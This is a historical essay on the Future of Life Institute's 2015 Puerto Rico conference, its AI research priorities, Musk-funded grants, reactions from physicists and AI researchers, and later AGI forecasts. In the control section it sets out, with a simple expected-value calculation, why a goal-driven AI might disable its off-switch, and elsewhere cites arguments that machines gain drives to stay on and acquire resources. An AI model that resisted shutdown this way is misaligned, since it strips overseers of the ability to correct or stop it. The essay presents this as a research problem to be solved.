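The research priorities document probably began earlier. Russell and colleagues acknowledged major input into the first version from János Kramár and Richard Mallah, both of FLI, and thanked eighteen people by name for feedback. Two of the eighteen, Horvitz and Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, are not in the conference booklet, so the consultation extended beyond the San Juan meeting. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) credited an unnamed member of its staff as organizer and "technical agenda author" of the conference and linked to the document. The staff member was almost certainly Daniel Dewey, the document's only author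 from the institute.

Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), who attended the conference as CSER's director, wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* that the priorities resulted from it. But the letter released on 11 January already refers to an attached priorities document. The published version of that document has more than eighty references, and it is hard to believe that anyone wrote it from scratch in the six days after the conference, although the January version may have been shorter.

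The most likely sequence is that FLI and Dewey drafted the document before the meeting, and that attendees commented on it and signed the letter in San Juan. Over the next few days FLI added signatures from people who had not attended, such as Hawking, Norvig and Horvitz. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark then revised the document for AI Magazine. Somebody must have sorted the list of signatories, because it puts the presidents of AI societies at the top and groups the staff of MIRI and FHI by employer. Its order therefore doesn't show when people signed, although the magazine's editor wrote that the earliest signatories appear in the order they signed.

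On this reading, the consensus was real in that people put their names to it, but FLI had probably worked out beforehand what the signatories could agree on.

### The research priorities

Russell and colleagues divided their list into short-term and long-term research. The short-term part begins with economic questions about which jobs machines will take over and when, what policies would help people who lose work, and whether GDP per head still measures welfare in a heavily automated economy. Its section on law and ethics covers liability for self-driving cars, the trade-offs such cars should make, autonomous weapons, privacy, and the professional duties of computer scientists.

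The technical research has four headings, which appear in both parts.

| Heading | Question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Checking an operating system's core mathematically, to rule out crashes | Proving that a system that rewrites itself will stay safe |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | A robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt so that it can collect it again | Getting a system to learn people's values from their behavior |
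| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Using machine learning to detect intruders and malware | Building "containers" for systems that might misbehave |
| Control | I built it wrong; can I fix it? | Handing control of a self-driving car back to a person | Designing systems that let people switch them off |

The difference between verification and validity matters because a system can pass one test and fail the other. A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behavior satisfies requirements ψ". A system with such a proof can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ is the wrong requirement. The vacuum cleaner's designers required it to collect as much dirt as possible, which it does perfectly, but they should have required a clean floor. No proof can establish that ψ is the right requirement, since nobody has a formal definition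 of "beneficial" to check it against.

Self-modifying systems raise a harder problem for verification. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A machine faces much the same obstacle when it tries to prove that a successor that reasons by the same rules is reliable. Russell and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear how to overcome this.

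Under the heading of control, the long-term worry is that a system with almost any task has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Suppose it assigns a value of 1 to finishing the task, and people will switch it off first with probability p. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 1 − p. If disabling the switch reduces that value by c, it gets 1 − c instead, so it does better by disabling the switch whenever c is smaller than p, even if it has no survival instinct. Systems without this tendency are called corrigible, and the three authors thought research on them looked tractable.

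"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" made a more modest case for starting on long-term problems than Tegmark had in early 2014. It argued that a "non-negligible" chance of human-level AI was enough to justify a modest investment, and made the same comparison to home insurance that Tegmark later used in *Life 3.0*. It also cited Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The insurance argument doesn't depend on this anecdote. Rutherford's mistake is a good reason not to trust confident pessimists, but the paper could equally have cited several confident optimists from early AI research who were wrong.

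Russell and colleagues also presented their list as a continuation of the 2009 panel's work, which tied it to a source AI researchers considered respectable. They left the intelligence explosion until the end and relied mostly on long quotations from the panel and a new Stanford study to discuss it. They quoted the panel's "overall skepticism", followed by its recommendation of more research. The long-term half also drew on at least six technical reports that MIRI published in 2014, so ideas from a small institute outside the universities reached AI Magazine under the names of a Berkeley professor, an Oxford researcher and an MIT physicist.

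### Musk's donation and the first grants

According to Conn, Musk announced a $10 million donation at the end of the conference. FLI made it public on 15 January in a statement that Siegel (2015) reprinted in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. Musk explained that leading AI researchers were saying AI safety was important and that he agreed with them. FLI likewise attributed the gift to the wide agreement behind the letter. But if Musk pledged the money in San Juan, he had seen agreement only among the people around him. He had also been worried since at least August 2014, so the researchers may have done more to persuade him that there were people worth funding than that the problem was serious.

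FLI opened applications on 22 January and received nearly 300. On 1 July it announced awards of about $7 million to 37 projects, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). Musk's gift supplied $6 million, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The awards averaged about $194,000 but varied widely. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reported $49,310 for a small forecasting project, enough for roughly one part-time researcher for a year. A joint Oxford and Cambridge center for AI policy received $1.5 million.

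Dietterich's grant was for learning systems that notice when they are failing to cope with situations their designers had not anticipated, which he called "unknown unknowns". Three other projects, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford, addressed the values problem from the priorities document by trying to infer what people want from what they do. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, Roff received $136,000 to study how to keep autonomous weapons under "meaningful human control".

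Tegmark told an interviewer that all investment until then had gone into making systems more intelligent (Malay Mail, 2015). This was an exaggeration, since MIRI and FHI had spent donors' money on AI risk for years. Open Philanthropy made the narrower and more accurate claim that these were the first grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on the subject.

Open Philanthropy also published the most useful criticism of the program. It praised the review panel and the quality of the proposals, but found the schedule rushed and the rules unclear to some applicants. FLI told finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. In hindsight that was a serious gap, because nearly all the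 systems people now worry about are based on deep learning. Open Philanthropy was a partner in the program, and FLI's staff reviewed its account before publication, so the criticism is more likely to be too gentle than too harsh.

Many of the winners had attended the San Juan conference, including Russell, Dietterich, Rossi and Roff. Russell and Rossi were also on FLI's scientific advisory board, and Tallinn had co-founded one of the two institutes behind the new center. In a field this small, some overlap was hard to avoid. Open Philanthropy's staff attended the final panel meeting and thought the panel favored neither established academics nor the existing AI safety groups.

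### What FLI asked for later

In its letter of January 2015, FLI asked for more research and did not ask anyone to stop building AI. That summer it published another letter, which Conn described as advocating a global ban on developing offensive autonomous weapons. In March 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and FLI's *Our history* credits that letter with starting a global debate. In October 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. FLI now lists about 134,000 signatures for that statement, roughly twelve times as many as for the letter of January 2015. In March 2026 it published a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" against replacing people with machines, and that September it co-sponsored a forum in New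 York where ministers called for negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. It also grades AI companies on safety, and Khalid (2026), in TIME's *Max Tegmark*, reported that the best mark that summer was a C+, for Anthropic. By 2026 FLI was spending much of its effort on getting governments to restrain companies like DeepMind, whose founders had helped organize the 2015 conference.

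## How physicists and AI researchers responded

### The press

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark wrote that the op-ed's place at the top of The Huffington Post's front page triggered a wave of media coverage that lasted for the rest of 2014. But The Atlantic wrote that May that few people seemed to care about such warnings. The coverage supports a weaker version of Tegmark's claim.

Haynes reported the op-ed for the UPI news agency on 3 May 2014 in *Stephen Hawking says threat of artificial intelligence a real concern*, and TheBlaze's *Stephen Hawking's Ominous Warning About Robots* (2014) followed two days later. Both stories appeared about two weeks after the Huffington Post version but within days of the one in The Independent, which TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* cited as its source. The British reprint, with Hawking's name in the headline, probably brought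 the op-ed more attention than the Huffington Post front page that delighted Tegmark.

Interest then seems to have faded. In early December Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Ingham and Mollard (2014), in *Artificial intelligence*, a report for the news agency AFP, wrote that dark views of AI had "returned to the headlines" thanks to him, and The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?* credited him with reviving the debate, which implies that coverage had not been continuous. Neither article mentions Tegmark or the op-ed. Bostrom's book and Musk's warnings had also given journalists reasons to write about AI risk. A few articles can't show how much coverage there was in total, but they suggest that it came in several bursts with different causes, and that the op-ed set off only the first. The Atlantic may also have been right, since its complaint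 was about the public, not the press.

Most of the attention to the op-ed went to Hawking. Even the Future of Humanity Institute, which the op-ed named as one of the few places doing serious research, described it on its website as Hawking's warning and left out his co-authors. The Humanist's *Cosmic Quest*, an interview with Tegmark, was unusual in crediting him with rallying Hawking and others. Press reaction to the op-ed is therefore poor evidence of what anyone thought of Tegmark.

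In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) also complained that within a day the media had called the open letter "apocalyptic" and a warning of a robot uprising. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, the New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, described a press that caricatured both sides, with some headlines announcing doom and others a reprieve.

### Physicists

Hawking, Wilczek and Aguirre were respected physicists, but as Tegmark's collaborators they were not independent judges of his case.

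Wilczek's emphasis also differed from Tegmark's. In *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence*, Wilczek (2015) wrote that AI is an artifact of human culture and not "the product of an alien invasion", although he had compared it to arriving aliens nine months earlier. Military AI alarmed him most, because designers would want an artificial soldier to be alert to threats and good at fighting them, and those traits would become paranoia and aggression if they went slightly wrong. In a later talk, *Ecology of Intelligence*, he said that AI would take "decades, if not centuries" to overtake human intelligence.

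The best source for the views of physicists outside Tegmark's circle is the website Edge, which asked a large group of intellectuals one question every year until 2018. The 2015 question was "What do you think about machines that think?" The prompt quoted Hawking's BBC remark and mentioned Bostrom and Martin Rees, but not Tegmark. Omohundro (2015), in *Edge Essay*, noted that the contributors had not seen each other's answers. The physicists were therefore responding to the general worry, not to Tegmark.

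Physicists mostly accepted the part of Tegmark's argument that came from physics. Carlo Rovelli, in Edge's *Just Other Natural Creatures Of A Natural World*, thought that anyone who considered thinking machines impossible must believe in something like black magic. Sean Carroll argued in *We Are All Machines That Think* (2015) that people are thinking machines, and didn't discuss the risk. John Mather, a Nobel laureate at NASA, came closest to Tegmark in *It's Going To Be A Wild Ride* (2015). He knew of no law of nature that forbids general AI, expected it "fairly soon" because of the trillions of dollars at stake, and warned that people might not survive it.

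Physicists who agreed about the laws of nature disagreed widely about when thinking machines might arrive. Rovelli compared the gap between the best computers and a child's brain to the gap between a drop of water and the Pacific, and called any discussion of how to deal with thinking machines "totally premature". Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, thought concern was rightly rising and the dispute was mainly about timescale, with cautious people expecting centuries. He had co-founded CSER, so he was hardly neutral. Neil Gershenfeld (2015), in *Yes, But*, expected the debate to become irrelevant because new technologies grow exponentially and then hit limits, at about the time when hopes and fears are most extreme. That is often true, but it doesn't show that the limit for machines lies below human ability.

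In *What, Me Worry?* (2015), Lawrence Krauss estimated that a computer with the capacity of a human brain would need at least 10 terawatts with existing technology, whereas the brain runs on about 10 watts. The ratio is 10¹², or about 2⁴⁰. Computing per watt was doubling roughly every three years, so he calculated that a computer would need 40 doublings, or 120 years, to match the brain's efficiency.

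The arithmetic is correct, but a thinking machine doesn't have to run on 10 watts. If it can draw a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, efficiency has to improve only 10,000-fold, which takes about 13 doublings, or 40 years. That puts the date at around 2055 on Krauss's own figures. The date also depends on how much computing the brain does, which nobody knew to within a factor of ten.

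Krauss saw advanced machines as partners and thought people could end the partnership if it stopped being worthwhile. He did not address the off-switch problem from the research priorities document.

In his three-sentence answer, *I Could Be Wrong*, Freeman Dyson (2015) wrote that he did not believe thinking machines were likely in the foreseeable future, and that if he was wrong, his thoughts on the question were irrelevant. In *What I think about What to Think About Machines That Think*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2015), who largely agreed with Tegmark, enjoyed Dyson's wit but found no substance in the answer. He complained that people who dismissed an intelligence explosion hardly ever gave more than slogans, and made an exception only for the economist Robin Hanson.

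The physicist Brian Keating responded to Tegmark directly in 2018, when he reviewed *Life 3.0* for Physics Today in *The dangerous allure of advanced AI* (Keating, 2018). He found the case for extreme care "persuasive" and thought Tegmark more optimistic than Hawking or Musk. He also complained that the book contained too much hagiography of Musk and too many plugs for funding FLI. These complaints are related, because Musk had paid for most of FLI's first grants.

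### AI researchers who thought the worry premature

The AI researchers whom AFP interviewed in December 2014 were mostly unimpressed by Hawking's warning. According to Ingham and Mollard, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia in Paris called it "over the top" and said no data supported it. Tony Cohn of Leeds said full AI was many decades away, "not in my lifetime certainly". Allan Tucker of Brunel University thought machines lacked the drive to survive that evolution had given people. But Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in his Edge essay that a machine doesn't need an evolved drive, because staying switched on and acquiring money or computing power help with most goals it might have.

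Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist behind the Roomba vacuum, was the firmest skeptic. By Tegmark's account, Brooks told him at a birthday party in December 2014 that he was 100% sure AGI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime. Tegmark emailed to ask whether he meant 99%, and Brooks replied, "No wimpy 99%. 100%."

The difference matters because 99% certainty leaves the 1% chance on which Tegmark had based his spending rule. The insurance argument in the priorities document requires only a "non-negligible" risk, so a skeptic can reject it only if almost certain that the harm won't happen. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* includes Brooks's reasons. He wrote that a program that labels a photograph correctly lacks the competence of a person who would give it the same label. He compared people who inferred that runaway AI was near to people who see a more efficient car engine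 and expect warp drives.

This is a good argument against inferring too much from deep learning's early successes. But Brooks also wrote that "we really have no idea" how hard the remaining work would be or how long it would take, which is inconsistent with being 100% sure that it would take more than forty years.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He also told Tegmark that such worry was a distraction that could slow AI down. Stuart Russell later answered in his book *Human Compatible* that a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Russell's version fits the situation of 2015 better, because companies were already spending heavily on developing advanced AI. Ng's point about slowing AI down deserved more attention than it got.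 If talk of catastrophe delays useful medicine, then guarding against catastrophe has a downside beyond the money spent on research. FLI's first grants were too small to slow AI down, but Ng's objection applies more strongly to its later calls for a pause and a prohibition.

In *AI Dangers* (2017), Dubhashi and Lappin gave a more technical reason for doubt. Almost all of deep learning's advances had come from supervised learning, in which people supply many examples labeled with the right answers. Dubhashi and Lappin considered a jump from there to superintelligence "more than fanciful".

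### What the signatories believed

Some of the most specific objections came from people who had signed the open letter. Peter Norvig wrote in the MIRI collection that I. J. Good's argument "fetishizes" intelligence by treating it as a single superpower. He had spent an hour thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and doubted that a machine thinking a thousand times faster would find one. He added that for some hard problems, no amount of cleverness can make up for a lack of computing power.

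His examples show that intelligence has limits, but the same limits apply to people. A machine could be dangerous without solving every problem if it outperformed people. Perfect play in chess becomes intractable as the board grows, yet computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s.

Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, took the intelligence explosion apart in his own Edge essay. He thought it would require a system to go through four steps again and again:

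1. Run experiments on the world.
2. Discover simplifying structures that make otherwise intractable reasoning possible.
3. Design and build new algorithms and computing mechanisms.
4. Give these creations the autonomy and resources to repeat the process.

Dietterich considered only the fourth step dangerous. He could not rule out an intelligence explosion, but he thought people could prevent one by limiting the resources that new systems receive, as engineers do whenever they test a device. One laboratory can easily impose such limits on itself, but getting everyone to do so is much harder. Joscha Bach, who had been in Puerto Rico, predicted in the same collection that every large organization would have to use generally intelligent machines or be "threatened with extinction".

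That October Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, who had convened the skeptical AAAI panel of 2009, published *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015). They wrote that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits on learning and reasoning algorithms, though they admitted that nobody had studied this formally. They asked computer scientists to concentrate on five nearer risks: software bugs, cyberattacks, machines taking instructions too literally, badly timed handovers between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. They still wanted research on losing control of AI, even if the risks were "very small and far in the future".

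Two leading signatories of the open letter supported it while doubting the scenario that worried Tegmark most. A post on the forum LessWrong described an earlier version of an article they wrote, which the BBC had covered, as downplaying existential risk. The post is now titled *(misleading title removed)*, and their position is in fact close to the text of the letter.

Russell shared more of Tegmark's concern than any other signatory did, because of how AI researchers approached their work. He wrote for Edge that they treated a machine's goals as somebody else's responsibility. If it made excellent decisions in pursuit of the wrong goal, they considered that "not the AI system's fault". Russell thought machines should have to learn what people value. He warned of "species-ending problems" if they became more capable than people without doing so, but noted that household robots and self-driving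 cars needed the same research much sooner. A skeptic about AGI could accept that argument because it did not depend on treating the research as insurance.

### Would it be bad for machines to replace people?

Richard Sutton disagreed with Tegmark about which future was desirable, not about dates. According to Tegmark, Sutton gave a "passionate defense" in Puerto Rico of the view that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Google co-founder Larry Page argued much the same at a party of Musk's that July, where, by Tegmark's account, he accused Musk of being "specieist" for favoring carbon over silicon. Tegmark, who opposed this position and called it digital utopianism, summarized both men's arguments only briefly.

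Tegmark replied at the time by asking how parents would feel if someone replaced their child with a machine. That shows that people would object, but not that they would be right to. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a better answer in his Edge essay. He did not think that machines should serve people forever, and would welcome a future full of strange, diverse and mostly happy minds. But he argued that a machine could equally prefer a universe of paperclips, and that intelligence alone would not make it see the mistake. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether machines would develop worthwhile values without people ensuring it. Sutton and Page were confident that a good outcome was likely if people left digital minds free, but in 2015 neither side had any such minds to study.

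In January 2015, Tegmark listed "It won't happen in our lifetime" and "Humans deserve to be replaced" among the "ill-informed views that permeate the blogosphere". Brooks had expressed the first view to him a month earlier, and Sutton had defended something close to the second at Tegmark's own conference. By 2017 Tegmark was fairer, writing that both schools of thought included world-leading experts and deserved to be taken seriously.

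### What the polls measured

FLI polled the AI researchers in Puerto Rico on when AGI would arrive. In *Life 3.0* Tegmark gave the median answer as 2055. According to an FLI text that Pressenza reposted, most of them guessed a date before 2060. Neither that text nor Tegmark's January essay, which briefly mentions the poll's result, states how many people answered.

In 2016, Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled the fellows of AAAI and reported the result in MIT Technology Review. The same year, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published the 2023 results in a journal.

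| Poll | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, January 2015 | AI researchers at the conference | When is AGI at least 50% likely? | Median 2055 |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 of 193 AAAI fellows | When will we achieve superintelligence? | 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% later, 25% never |
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 conference authors | When will machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 50% chance within 45 years |
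| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | The same | 50% chance by 2047 |

The median date given by the people in Puerto Rico was only about six years earlier than that of the much broader 2016 survey, although they had chosen to come and so would be expected to give unusually early dates. Etzioni surveyed AAAI fellows, senior researchers elected for their achievements, and more than half of them did not reply. Grace's surveys reached younger and more international researchers, but only about a fifth of those invited answered in 2016, and a smaller share in 2023. People who found the subject interesting were probably more likely to reply.

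According to the headline of Etzioni's article, experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that he had not asked the experts about threats. A researcher who expects superintelligence in thirty years falls into Etzioni's "more than 25 years" group, and may be very worried about it.

The dates are unreliable. In 2016, Grace's team got an answer of 45 years when they asked about automating all tasks, but about 120 years when they asked about automating all jobs. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do the jobs too. A gap of about 75 years between two similar questions suggests that the respondents had no settled view. Grace herself regards such guesses as only weak evidence (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn't a great guide*).

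The 2016 survey also covered how much priority society should give to research on reducing AI's risks, which is closer to what Tegmark had campaigned for. About 48% of respondents wanted more and 12% wanted less. These polls can't show whether Tegmark changed anyone's mind, because nobody had asked a comparable group the same question before the open letter, and none of the polls included questions about him or FLI.

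### The expectations of 2015 in late 2026

Shane Legg, who helped organize the Puerto Rico conference, now gives a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term to mean roughly a system that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, which is a lower bar than matching humans at every cognitive task. He is a long-standing optimist who had centered his forecast on 2028 as early as 2011, so his estimate is stronger evidence that events have not forced him to retreat from that forecast than that he has changed his mind.

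Some expectations from 2015 and 2016 already look too slow. Respondents to Grace's first survey did not give AI even odds of routinely proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals until around 2060. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points in a plane, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Dubhashi and Lappin's point about supervised learning is also outdated, since language models acquire most of their abilities from unlabelled text. Brooks had allowed that deep learning might reach a "fatal dead end", but so far it has not.

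If Legg is right, the Puerto Rico median of 2055 is decades too late, but the date remains untested because AGI in the full sense has not arrived. Brooks's certainty that it won't arrive in Tegmark's lifetime is also untested, since Tegmark is 59. Grace's respondents expected machines to drive trucks better than people by 2027 and to outperform surgeons by 2053. Dietterich's claim that engineers can stop an intelligence explosion by rationing resources can be properly tested only when systems can carry out his first three steps without help.
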